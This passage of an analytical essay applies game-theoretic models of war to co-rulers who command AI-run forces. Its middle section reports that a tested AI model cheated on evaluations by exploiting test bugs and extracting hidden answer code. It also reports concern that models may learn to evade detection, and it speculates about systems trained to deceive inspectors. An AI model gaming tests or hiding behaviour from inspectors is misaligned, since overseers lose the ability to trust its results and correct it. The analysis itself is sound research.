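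They do find that public commitments can prevent war, but not by revealing whether a ruler is weak or strong. Suppose weak and strong rulers alike commit themselves to getting at least 0.44, and the penalty for backing down is large enough that even a weak A would rather fight than take less. B's low offer now has to be 0.44, so he saves less if A is weak. He makes it only if he thinks the probability that A is weak is above 0.625, instead of 0.45. If he puts the probability at 0.55, the commitment stops him from risking war with a low offer. Co-rulers without a public would lack this protection.

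Unelected leaders can have audiences too. Tarar and Leventoğlu note that an autocrat is less likely than an elected leader to be punished for backing down, but that the punishment may be prison or death. They cite research by Weeks that finds similar audience costs in some dictatorships, particularly where groups that might challenge the leader can coordinate. Among five co-rulers, the other three would watch a dispute between A and B and might demand more from whoever gave way. Backing down could therefore hurt either of them even though nobody outside the five had a say.

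Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, gives a more general result that does not assume any particular order of offers. In the model, two leaders have private information about their willingness or ability to fight, and citizens may also have to approve a settlement. A mediator proposes a schedule of settlements based on what each leader reports about himself, and Liu asks whether any schedule can rule out war completely.

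If war never happens, a leader can't be punished with war for exaggerating. He will report whatever gets him the best deal, so leaders of every type must end up with the same payoff. That payoff must be at least what the strongest type expects from fighting, or the strongest type would refuse to settle. Audience costs can change how much a leader values a settlement, but they can't make him report honestly. Liu concludes that they are irrelevant to whether leaders have an incentive to settle peacefully.

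What matters is whether there is enough to satisfy both sides at their strongest. If citizens have no say, Liu's condition becomes

W<sub>A</sub>(strongest) + W<sub>B</sub>(strongest) ≤ 1,

where W is what a ruler expects from fighting, given what he believes about the other. In the example with d = 0.2, a strong A expects 0.56 and B expects 0.24 + 0.24w. The sum is no more than 1 as long as w is at most 0.83. Between 0.45 and 0.83, therefore, a deal exists that both prefer to fighting, but B will gamble on a lower offer if he is free to choose. A mediator who could present 0.56 as the only deal available would prevent the fight.

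| d (share destroyed) | B gambles on the low offer if A is weak with probability above | No deal can rule out a fight if A is weak with probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.77 | (a deal always exists) |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

When the sides would lose very little by fighting, even a powerful mediator can do little. In the last two rows, B is rarely willing to gamble on a low offer when he would also accept the safe one to avoid a fight.

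Liu's result means that losing the public's power to punish a bluff need not make peace impossible. Losing the public's veto could, because in the model a war may hurt citizens more than it hurts their leader, and their losses count only if they have a say. Suppose each ruler at his strongest expects to win with probability 0.6, and fighting costs a ruler 0.05 and a citizen 0.25. If only the rulers count, each needs 0.55 of what is at stake, and the total of 1.10 makes a guaranteed peace impossible. If citizens on each side have half the weight, each side needs 0.45, and a settlement can satisfy both because the total is 0.90. Losing the veto could have the opposite effect if a ruler fears for his life, because he might lose more from a fight than his citizens do.

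### How hard AI strength is to measure

Generals could count an enemy's divisions and compare them with those in earlier wars. Comparing two AI systems is harder, even in peacetime and with the developer's help. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published its attempt to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

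The answer depended on what METR did about cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests and used methods that the tasks did not allow. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It got three very different results:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
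|---|---|---|
| As failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. Even without this problem, its estimates can have wide ranges. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

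These tests measure software work, and nobody knows how to convert a time horizon into a probability of winning a fight. A ruler would also have to decide how to count cheating. A model that breaks into the test instead of doing the task has failed as a programmer, but the same skill could be decisive in a cyberattack. Its owner might judge his strength by the largest figure, while his rival used the smallest.

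METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other test scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art. Co-rulers might be able to narrow their estimates of each other's systems in the same way if those systems came from known developers, but this would be harder if each had secretly trained his own.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that humans and AI systems would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a conflict between them. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Test scores don't translate into chances of victory, the fighting would use new methods, and neither side would have earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Developers also can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions.

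Most, but not all, of this also applies to two humans who command AI forces. Goldstein points out that humans don't know how well weapons designed for use against people would work against machines, but two robot armies would be more alike. He also expects trouble because AI systems make decisions much faster than people do, but co-rulers might have equally fast systems.

Goldstein recognises that being hard to predict is not enough to cause a war, since both sides might be uncertain in the same way. If A and B both think A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, they both act on the average of 0.55 and can settle as easily as if they knew the true chance. He gives three reasons to expect disagreement anyway. AI systems and humans may reason differently from the same evidence, humans may be overconfident because they don't take AI seriously as an opponent, and bluffing may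 be more effective when nobody can check the facts.

Goldstein's first two reasons for disagreement are weaker for co-rulers. If they consult similar AI advisers about the same evidence, they may reach similar conclusions, perhaps more similar than human generals would. They will also have little doubt that AI can fight. But each would have evidence that the other lacked. A could secretly test his own systems as often as he liked, while B would see only what A let him see. Bluffing is the most serious of Goldstein's reasons here, because poor measurement would make a ruler's false claims hard to expose.

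More capable AI won't necessarily solve this. Hammond, Chan and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that bargaining under uncertainty fails because the parties have reasons to make risky demands and hide what they know. An AI adviser could calculate B's best offer more accurately than B could, but if w is 0.5 and d is 0.2, it would still advise him to gamble.

### Inspection and conditional disclosure

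Third parties have sometimes provided information that rivals couldn't get from each other. Liu cites Robert Gates's mediation between India and Pakistan in 1990, when Gates told both sides that a war would be harmful and promised to use American spy satellites to check that they kept their word. His information did not depend on what either government chose to show him. Co-rulers might find a foreign state willing to do the same, but that state would have its own reasons to mislead them.

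An inspector who relies on the inspected party is in a weaker position, so a co-ruler would want one whose report his rival could not block. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and to information about incidents inside OpenAI. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and says the review did not change its conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block some of those conclusions, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

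He would also have to worry that the systems were behaving differently because they were being inspected. METR observed that the model was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. It warned that if later models misbehave less, this may be because they have learned to avoid detection. METR was concerned about models hiding bad behaviour from their developers, but a ruler might deliberately train his systems to deceive inspectors, so that he looked either too weak to be a threat or strong enough to be feared.

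AI might allow inspections that people could not carry out. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that two AI agents could each place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other's complete code but could not act outside the box. They would report only what both sides had agreed to disclose, and if either tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. In the case of the software flaw, the copies might report that A's chance of winning was 0.7 without revealing why. B could then offer 0.56 or more, and A would keep his secret.

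In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton makes the same distinction between military strength and the secret technology behind it. A ruler might be willing to prove his strength, but it may be difficult to do so without revealing the technology. Even from the bare number 0.7, B would learn that he had a serious weakness somewhere, and he could start looking for it.

The box would also have to contain the right copy of A's AI. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent must somehow show that the code it has shared actually governs its behaviour. Co-rulers' strength would also depend on robots, power stations and chips, so checking the code would not be enough. The copy could honestly report what it knew about these, but A might have given it false records. The copy also could not prove how much A feared death. At most, it could show what orders he had left with his machines,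 and he might change them later.

If such disclosure were possible, a ruler who went first and revealed everything unconditionally could find that his rival used the information and revealed nothing. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore study conditional disclosure. Each party adopts a rule to reveal its private information and carry out an agreed plan if the others have adopted matching rules. If someone hasn't, the rest reveal nothing to him and punish him.

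They prove that parties with this ability can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least as much as he could expect if the others were punishing him. This includes every outcome in which no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. A strong A could therefore prove his strength and avoid a needless fight, without giving B a chance to learn A's secrets and then ignore the agreement. The proof doesn't require that the parties have an incentive to report honestly, because what they disclose can be verified.

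They also show how computer programs could do this without waiting for each other forever. Each program usually cooperates only after checking that the others would cooperate with it, but with a small probability ε it discloses and cooperates without checking. This makes it slightly exploitable, but if ε is 1 per cent, DiGiovanni and Clifton's formula limits the gain from cheating to about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

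Conditional disclosure requires that someone can verify the information, that the parties agree on which of many possible bargains to carry out, and, most importantly, that their promises not to misuse what they learn are binding. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have the transparency and ability to make binding promises that the scheme needs. It therefore solves the problem of private information only if the parties have already solved much of the problem of trust. Whether AI systems that carry out an agreement could supply that trust is a separate question.

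Clifton gives further reasons why capable AI systems might still fail to disclose private information. They may be able to start a war before they can inspect one another properly. Building more transparent systems may take time that a competitor could use to get ahead. And a very complex system's willingness to fight may be impossible to summarise without running computationally demanding simulations of the system. The first two reasons seem particularly relevant to co-rulers, who might come to power during a rapid advance in AI. Clifton adds that partial progress could make things worse, because a ruler who can make his threats more credible but can't yet verify his rival's strength may threaten more often.

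### Why a fight would continue

Powell accepts that private information matters, but thinks it explains the beginning of a conflict better than its length. Once two sides have fought for some time, they should know a good deal about each other, so they should settle if ignorance was all that kept them from doing so.

The length of many civil wars is difficult to explain by private information. Powell cites Fearon's figures on 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Fearon thinks that after a few years, the fighters on both sides usually have an accurate picture of each other's abilities and resolve. Wars between states tend to be shorter, so private information may explain a larger part of them. Seventy-eight such wars between 1816 and 1985 averaged about 15 months, and 13 of them lasted three years or more.

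Private information explains only part of Powell's example of Britain and Hitler. The growing concessions that Britain and France made in the 1930s can be seen as a way to find out how much Hitler wanted without conceding more than necessary, since a less dissatisfied opponent would have stopped at one of the earlier offers. This account does not fit Britain's firmer stance in 1939, when it knew more. Powell considers the reply that Germany was the uninformed side and expected Britain to back down again over Poland. He thinks this could fit 1939, but finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 by doubt about Britain's resolve.

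This objection matters more for co-rulers the longer they would fight. If one of them could destroy or capture another's forces in a night, neither would have time to learn from the fighting, and a mistaken low offer would be enough to explain the whole conflict. If the fight lasted for months, AI systems on both sides would have large amounts of data about what the other side could do, and ignorance would become a less convincing explanation. The rulers might keep each other partly ignorant by changing their software every few days, so that what an opponent had learned last week was no longer true. But robot losses and captured factories would still be hard to hide, and rulers who kept fighting after they understood each other's strength would probably have some other reason not to settle.

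## Shifts in power and preventive attack

Two rulers who know everything about each other's forces may still fight if one of them is about to become stronger. The rising ruler would make concessions to keep the peace until his new forces are ready, but his rival knows that the concessions will stop once they are. The rival may therefore launch a preventive attack while he still has a good chance of winning. Powell gives an exact condition under which no bargain can prevent such an attack.

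### The most a rising ruler can promise

Earlier examples treated the prize as a single sum, but here it yields 1 every year. Both rulers value each year's yield at δ times the previous year's, so all the yields together are worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20 if δ is 0.95. Suppose A and B are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and a fight destroys a tenth of every year's yield (d = 0.1). Each can then expect 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9 from fighting now.

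Now suppose both know that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.7 next year and stay there. A can then expect 0.7 × 0.9 × 20 = 12.6 from fighting, so he will never settle for less. That leaves B at most 7.4 from next year onwards, which is worth 7.03 today. A can also hand over all of this year's yield, worth 1, so his best believable offer is 8.03. B attacks now because he can expect 9 from doing so.

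The fight destroys 2, and both rulers would have preferred a deal that gave B 9.5 and A 10.5. A might sign it sincerely, but to honour it he would have to accept about 11 from next year, when he could get 12.6 by force. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.6, his best believable offer to B would be 9.74, and B would have no reason to attack.

To state this generally, let T be the value of the whole future, F<sub>A</sub> and F<sub>B</sub> what the rulers can secure by fighting now, and F<sub>A</sub>′ what A can secure next year. The most A can credibly offer is 1 + δ(T − F<sub>A</sub>′), and B attacks if F<sub>B</sub> is larger. Because 1 + δT equals T, this rearranges to what Powell calls the inefficiency condition:

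δF<sub>A</sub>′ − F<sub>A</sub> > T − (F<sub>A</sub> + F<sub>B</sub>).

The left side is the growth in what A can take by force. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what is left after each ruler gets as much as he could by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 2. A rise to 0.7 makes the left side 2.97, and a rise to 0.6 makes it 1.26.

When the condition holds, every peaceful bargain fails, even one in which A keeps only what he could win by force. Better information would not help, because neither ruler in this calculation is bluffing or mistaken. If the condition doesn't hold, a bargain is possible, but the rulers might still fail to reach it.

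### How large a shift is too large

Putting the fighting payoffs into the condition gives the smallest shift that makes B attack:

Δ > [d + (1 − δ)p(1 − d)] / [δ(1 − d)].

For very patient rulers, whose δ is close to 1, this becomes Δ(1 − d) > d. B attacks when his loss from waiting, which is Δ times what a fight would leave, is greater than d, the amount a fight would destroy.

For evenly matched rulers, the thresholds are:

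| δ (discount factor) | d = 0.02 | d = 0.10 | d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| close to 1 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

If a fight would destroy half of everything, no shift in power is large enough to cause a preventive attack, however patient the rulers are. If it would destroy only 2 per cent, a shift of 2 or 3 percentage points is enough when the rulers are very patient.

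Even an uncertain shift can lead B to attack, because he compares what he can get today with what he expects to get later. A one-in-two chance that A gains 0.4 counts the same as a sure gain of 0.2. Suppose A is about to train an AI system that might make him unbeatable, raising his chance of winning from 0.5 to 1. With d at 0.1, a very patient B attacks if he thinks the training has more than a 22 per cent chance of making A unbeatable. With d at 0.02, the threshold falls to just over 4 per cent.

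Fear of death, by contrast, makes a preventive attack less likely. If each ruler counts his own death as a loss of half the prize, the threshold for very patient rulers with d at 0.1 rises from 0.11 to about 0.43. B is more afraid to attack now, and A will be more afraid to fight for a larger share later. But if A is going to become certain to win, A will no longer have that fear, so B attacks now.

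### Patience and speed

Patience is a problem when power is shifting, although theorists of cooperation usually see it as a help because someone who cares about the future has more to lose by cheating. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) had already questioned that view, on the ground that parties have to agree on a deal before anyone can enforce it, and that the problems of agreeing and enforcing interact. With shifting power the reason is simpler, because the only thing A can give B that he can't later take back is this year's yield. If δ is 0.80, the whole future is worth five years' yield, so one year is a fifth of that. If δ is 0.95, one year is only a twentieth, which matters little to a very patient B.

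A fast shift in power is more likely to provoke an attack than a slow one, for the same reason. With δ again at 0.95, suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.9. If it rises within a year, A can credibly offer B only 4.6, which is less than the 9 B gets by attacking. If it rises in ten equal yearly steps, A can give B almost the entire yield for ten years without ever being tempted to fight. That is worth about 10.2 to B, so he waits.

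A sudden shift can also make impatient rulers behave like patient ones. At a yearly δ of 0.80, the threshold in the middle column is 0.26 for a shift that takes a year. If the shift takes a month, A can offer only one month's yield in the meantime, and the threshold falls to about 0.12.

### Concessions that make the other side stronger

The bargain itself can also make A stronger, if it gives him factories or robots. If B gave up a little, A would use it to demand more. B can foresee this and might prefer to fight at the start.

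In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) worked out when this happens. In his basic model, two states divide territory in every period. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. Fearon notes that the model could also describe a dictator who bargains with an opposition over revenue or civil liberties.

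He found that the two sides never fight if neither loves risk, they can divide the territory as finely as they like, and the chance of winning changes smoothly with the territory each side holds. A small concession weakens B only slightly and gives B another period of peace. A can therefore always find a demand small enough that B would rather concede than fight, and A also prefers making that demand to fighting.

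B can lose everything even if the peace holds. Suppose a ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the resources, and the damage to B from a fight would equal one year's total yield. If δ is 0.80, A can take another 4 per cent of the total resources every year, and B, who began with half, has nothing after 13 years. If δ is 0.95, A can take only 0.25 per cent a year, and B's half lasts two centuries. In this example patience protects B, because he cares more about the strength he would lose with each slice.

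Whether one side disappears depends on how much a ruler's share of resources affects his chance of winning. If going from 50 to 60 per cent of the resources raises his chance only to 0.55, the division tends to settle near equality. If it raises his chance to 0.7, whoever starts ahead gradually takes nearly everything. Fearon calls the first case defence dominance and the second offence dominance. Nobody knows which would describe rulers with AI-run forces, but if a small software advantage let one ruler seize the other's robots, the situation would be closer to offence dominance.

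In the model, a state gives up its last territory without fighting because resisting would be worse than losing it. But a co-ruler who gives up his last forces has to trust the winner with his life, so he may find them worth fighting for even if he gave up the rest peacefully.

### A decisive AI system as a concession

Small concessions stop preventing war if one of them abruptly changes the odds of winning. Fearon's examples are a river or mountain range, where the side that crosses gains a large advantage, and strategic territory such as the Golan Heights. In his model, even a small jump in the odds leads to war if the side that wants more would rather fight than accept the present division and both sides are patient enough.

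Powell attributes this result to the model's assumption that a war has a fixed cost, however long the winner holds the territory. For very patient states, that cost is negligible compared with the long-term gain. If fighting instead destroys a fraction d of every future year's yield, a jump is sure to cause a war only if it is at least d/(1 − d), the same threshold as before. Although he thinks jumps of that size are less plausible in geography, they may be more plausible in AI.

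Suppose that A and B are evenly matched and jointly control an AI system that defends the country's computer networks. A receives only 0.40 of the yearly prize but could expect 0.45 from a fight, so B has to concede something. Suppose the only concession B has left is sole control of the system, which would raise A's chance of winning to 0.8. A could then insist on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 a year, leaving B no more than 0.28. Since B can expect 0.45 by fighting now, he fights if both are very patient.

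With a less powerful system, the outcome depends on who makes the offers. If the system would raise A's chance of winning only to 0.6, A could later secure 0.54 by force. If B made the offers, he could keep the other 0.46, slightly more than he would get by fighting now. If A made them, B would get only 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so he would fight rather than hand over the system. According to Powell, a declining side with more bargaining power can tolerate larger adverse shifts before it fights.

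This example depends on B having nothing else to offer. He could instead give A a larger share of something with no military value, though there may be no such thing in an economy where money buys chips and robots. Also, unlike the Golan Heights, both rulers can have the software at once. If B kept a copy of the system, the concession might hardly change the odds of winning a war, although the rulers would still have to divide the computing power to run it.

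The jump may be only imagined. Fearon mentions Harrison Wagner's suggestion that people may think in thresholds, so leaders believe they have a chance with what they hold now but would surely be crushed if they conceded any more. A ruler who thinks this way about one data centre may fight for it even if an engineer could show that losing it would make little difference.

### What followers did to slow the shift

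States have usually been able to see shifts in power coming, because armies had to recruit and train people and economies grew by a few per cent a year. Powell recounts that at a conference in November 1937, Hitler said Germany's relative military strength would peak in 1943–45, and that he was resolved to solve its "problem of space" by then at the latest. He was planning conquest rather than defence, but his timing was based on a decline in relative strength that he expected to begin six to eight years later.

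An automated army could improve much faster. Once a ruler had a better model, he could install it within days on every robot he owned. Robots, chips and power plants would still take months or years to build, so the speed of the shift in power would depend on how much of a ruler's strength lay in software. If better software could disable or capture the other side's machines, even a large stock of hardware would not slow the shift much.

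Followers also let rulers offer challengers something more lasting than a year's income. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, describes models in which a challenger has a temporary advantage, for example during unrest. The ruler appeases him by giving power to institutions, which continue to benefit him after the advantage has gone. Luo objects that these models take the strength of the institutions as given. In practice, much of that strength came from followers, whom co-rulers would lack.

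Luo's own model does not require outside enforcement. An opposition sometimes gets an opportunity to fight the ruler. When it doesn't, the ruler may get an opportunity to increase her power, up to a physical limit set by factors like military technology and geography. The opposition therefore has a reason to fight early, before she becomes too strong. But she can choose how much power to gain, and she may hold back if gaining more would provoke a fight.

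A ruler can't credibly hold back from grabbing power if the physical limit on how powerful she can become is very high, and AI raises that limit if it lets one ruler become almost unbeatable. Surprisingly, she also can't credibly hold back if the limit is very low. Raising a very low limit can help, because an opposition with more to fear from a power grab can more believably threaten to punish one. At intermediate limits, several peaceful arrangements are possible. But unless the limit is fairly low, the two sides may still fight because each expects the other not to hold back.

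The model is close to the situation of co-rulers, except that either ruler could be the one who might grow, and both might be growing at once. If their strength rises at the same rate, that growth gives neither a reason to attack, because only relative strength affects the odds of winning.

A shift in power within the ruling group can also lead to war with a foreign state. In Powell's model, the faction in power decides whether to fight the foreign state, and the faction out of power receives just enough to keep it from rebelling. Suppose the ruling faction has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if it settles with the foreign state and a 90 per cent chance if it fights and wins. Suppose also that its state would win the war with probability 0.6 and that the war would destroy 0.2.

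If the excluded faction still gets 30 per cent of the state's resources, there are settlements that both the leading faction and the foreign state prefer to war. If it gets only 10 per cent, there are none, because losing office is then so bad for the leaders that they would rather gamble on the war. These shares are invented, but the model does imply that a smaller share for the excluded faction leaves less room for a settlement. An excluded politician with no voters or loyal regiments to call on can be kept quiet with very little, so co-rulers may have more reason than elected leaders to fight abroad to stay in power at home. An excluded co-ruler who kept his own army would have to be given a larger share.

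The loss of followers also removes shifts in power that come from popularity. A dictator used to have reason to strike first against a minister who became too popular or a general whose troops adored him. Co-rulers would worry instead about each other's laboratories and factories.

### How quickly the lead in AI changes hands

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests of language models into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

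The lead has changed often since then. In July 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counted 17 changes since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index run by Artificial Analysis.

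Many of these leads are tiny. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, each with a confidence interval more than 11 points wide, so the index can't show which is ahead. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly double the earlier rate. That is about 2 points every seven weeks, much less than the width of the confidence intervals, so some of the 17 changes of lead may be measurement error.

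Leads between countries last longer. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. It also found that models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

None of these figures measures Δ, because index scores, like METR's time horizons, don't convert into odds of winning a fight. The companies also learn from each other by hiring each other's staff and studying each other's released models, which co-rulers might prevent. A co-ruler who kept his best system secret, and perhaps cut off his rivals' supply of chips, might hold a lead for longer than any company has. He might also have unreleased systems well ahead of anything on an index.

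The record shows that the best available AI can change within weeks, much faster than the balance between two conscript armies shifts in peacetime. This speed alone doesn't favour war, because if the lead passes back and forth by small margins, each shift may stay below the threshold for preventive attack, at least when fighting would destroy much.

But even a temporary lead can be dangerous. The inefficiency condition depends on what A could secure by fighting next period, whether or not he would still be ahead the period after. If A can win in seven weeks, a seven-week lead is as alarming to B as a permanent one, because the victory would outlast the lead. Once A is ahead, he has a similar reason to attack, because he knows his advantage is about to disappear. If the lead kept switching between co-rulers, each would repeatedly have a reason to attack.

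### The argument about states and superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the same reasoning to states. It argues that a government which first built AI far beyond human ability might gain a decisive military advantage, so its rivals have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. If the leading state could guarantee that it would share the benefits and never use its advantage against them, the rivals would do better to let the project continue. But nobody could hold the state to that guarantee once it had the advantage.

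One reply is that a war between nuclear powers might destroy half or more of what they value, and at that level of d no shift in the odds would justify one. This is a good argument against an invasion but a weaker one against sabotage, which destroys far less unless it escalates.

It is also uncertain whether being first would be decisive. A state seven months behind may catch up before the leader turns better AI into better weapons. That depends on how fast the leader's AI improves itself and what it can do to rivals in the meantime, and nobody has good evidence about either.

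A third reply is that sabotage would only delay a rival, whereas in Powell's model a fight eliminates the loser for good. Sabotaging a data centre leaves the other state with its engineers, and probably with copies of its models, so the attacker suffers the losses of a fight and might have to attack again next year.

The leading state could also bargain over the cause of the shift. For example, it could agree to cap its own training runs, provided that others could verify the cap. If it can slow its rise enough, the shift will not give its rivals a reason to attack preventively.

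Most of these replies are less reassuring when the rivals are individuals. Co-rulers share a country and perhaps a capital, and a fight between two of them might do little damage to anything that either cares about. An attack on a person can also be final, unlike an attack on a state's laboratories. If B kills A, B may take over A's engineers and data centres. A co-ruler who breaks his word has only his few colleagues to fear, whereas a state risks sanctions and the loss of allies.

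Co-rulers may find it easier to bargain over the cause of a shift in power because they could monitor each other. They would draw on the same electricity grid, buy from the same few suppliers, and probably have people or machines inside each other's facilities. A large training run is hard to hide from someone who can see how much electricity it uses. A better algorithm is much easier to hide, and a ruler who suspects that another has one may attack on that suspicion alone.

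An old ruler who cares little about what happens after his death also gives less weight to the future. If he values next year at 0.95 of this year and has a 5 per cent chance of dying of natural causes before it comes, his effective δ is about 0.90. With d at 0.1, this raises the shift in power needed to trigger a preventive attack between evenly matched rulers from 0.14 to 0.18. He would therefore be somewhat less likely to attack preventively than a young ruler, or one who expected AI to extend his life.

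## First-strike advantage and the cost of standing guard

A ruler may attack now because he expects to be weaker next year. He may also attack when nobody's forces are growing, because whoever attacks first is more likely to win.

Suppose A wins with probability p + f if he attacks and p − f if B attacks him, so f measures how much it helps to move first. A can expect (p + f)(1 − d) from attacking, and B can expect (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Neither will respect a division that gives him less than that. Together they need more than 1, which is all there is to divide, when

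2f(1 − d) > d.

For evenly matched rulers (p = 0.5), the thresholds are:

| d (share destroyed) | No stable division if the attacker wins more than | Share of the rival's forces that a surprise attack must destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51.0% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 52.6% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 55.6% | 20% |
| 0.20 | 62.5% | 40% |
| 0.50 | (no advantage is large enough) | (no advantage is large enough) |

The last column assumes that both sides start with equal forces, that the attacker loses nothing in his opening strike, and that each side's chance of winning is then proportional to its remaining forces. Under these assumptions, a strike has to destroy a fraction greater than 2d of the rival's forces.

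Powell points out that both rulers would still prefer some deals to war. Suppose d is 0.2 and the attacker wins 70 per cent of the time. If A attacks, he can expect 0.56 and B 0.24, so both would do better with a 60–40 split. But B would get 0.56 by attacking first, so he won't respect a deal that gives him 0.4. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power. If A talks instead of attacking, B can strike first, which would cut A's chance of winning from 70 to 30 per cent. The condition is the same as the one for preventive attack by very patient rulers, with 2f in place of Δ.

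Dealing with each other repeatedly doesn't solve this. Traders who meet every week can punish a cheat the next time they meet, but Fearon notes that a gunslinger who has been shot in the back can't punish anyone.

Fearon also separates this advantage from other things people call an offensive advantage. If an attacker merely suffers smaller losses than a defender, the range of stable deals narrows, but some deal survives as long as attacking involves some loss. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, rulers who care most about survival may become more cautious. Only better odds for the attacker create the gunslingers' problem. Fear of death raises the threshold here too. If each ruler counts his own death as a loss of half the prize, the attacker must win about 77 per cent of the time when d is 0.2, rather than 62.5 per cent.

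The Game Theory 101 course page *Preemptive War* says that first-strike advantages rarely exceed the costs of war, so preemptive wars are probably uncommon. It adds that smaller advantages still narrow the bargaining range and so contribute to wars with other causes. If d is 0.2 and the attacker wins 60 per cent of the time, the stable deals between equals run only from 0.48 to 0.52, a fifth of the width without a first-strike advantage.

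An advantage in moving first also gives rulers more reason to keep secrets. In Fearon's account of the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan might have got concessions by showing Russia how it planned to fight, but that would have made the plan less likely to work.

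### Mutual fear

Even when a stable deal exists, each ruler may attack because he expects the other to. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call this the Hobbesian trap. A war that starts this way is preemptive rather than preventive, because the attacker is trying to strike before an attack that seems imminent.

Take two equal rulers who each hold half the prize, with d at 0.2 and f at 0.1. Striking a peaceful colleague is worth 0.48, slightly less than the 0.5 each already has. A ruler who waits while the other strikes can expect only 0.32, and if both strike at once each can expect 0.40. Striking is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks the chance of an attack is above 20 per cent. In general the threshold is

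1 − 2f(1 − d)/d.

At f = 0.05 the threshold is 60 per cent, and at f = 0.12 it is only 4 per cent. So two rulers who both prefer peace can be very close to war. Fear of death again makes war less likely. With the same loss of half the prize, the threshold in the first example rises from 20 to 63 per cent.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, neither player knows how much the other dislikes attacking, and there is a small chance that the other would attack no matter what. Players who dislike attacking least attack because they fear facing such an opponent. This makes an attack more likely, so players who dislike attacking somewhat more become afraid and attack too. Under some assumptions, this continues until everyone attacks.

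For example, suppose that 5 per cent of the people who might be in B's position would attack regardless, another 10 per cent would attack if they thought the chance of being attacked was 5 per cent, another 20 per cent if they thought it was 15 per cent, and the rest if they thought it was 35 per cent. If the same is true of the people who might be in A's position, the chance of attack rises from 5 to 15 to 35 to 100 per cent. If the last group would tolerate a 50 per cent chance, it stops rising at 35. Whether a few aggressive people can start a war among the rest therefore depends on how much danger the rest will tolerate. Baliga and Sjöström say that talk or costly signals of good intentions can help, but that in general only a binding treaty removes the trap.

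The usual historical example is July 1914, when each power supposedly feared that waiting would let its enemy strike a decisive blow. Baliga and Sjöström mention Fritz Fischer's view that Germany wanted territory and markets. If he is right, mutual fear does not fully explain the war.

Fear also makes false alarms dangerous. Baliga and Sjöström note that a side that must respond quickly to an attack will look for signs of one, and has no time to clear up a misunderstanding. Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 10,000, and B's warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, there is only a 9 per cent chance that an attack is under way. B should wait if his threshold for striking first is 20 per cent, but he will strike if it is 4 per cent.

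### What changes when the forces are automated

Human forces made surprise difficult. If a plot needs 20 officers and each has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, it has a 36 per cent chance of staying secret. Suppose a surprise attack gives an f of 0.2 and a leaked plot gives no advantage. The average f is then about 0.07, well below the 0.125 at which equal rulers run out of stable deals when d is 0.2. A ruler who needs only machines keeps the full 0.2, which is above that threshold, so peace that was stable under human command might no longer be stable, even with the same weapons.

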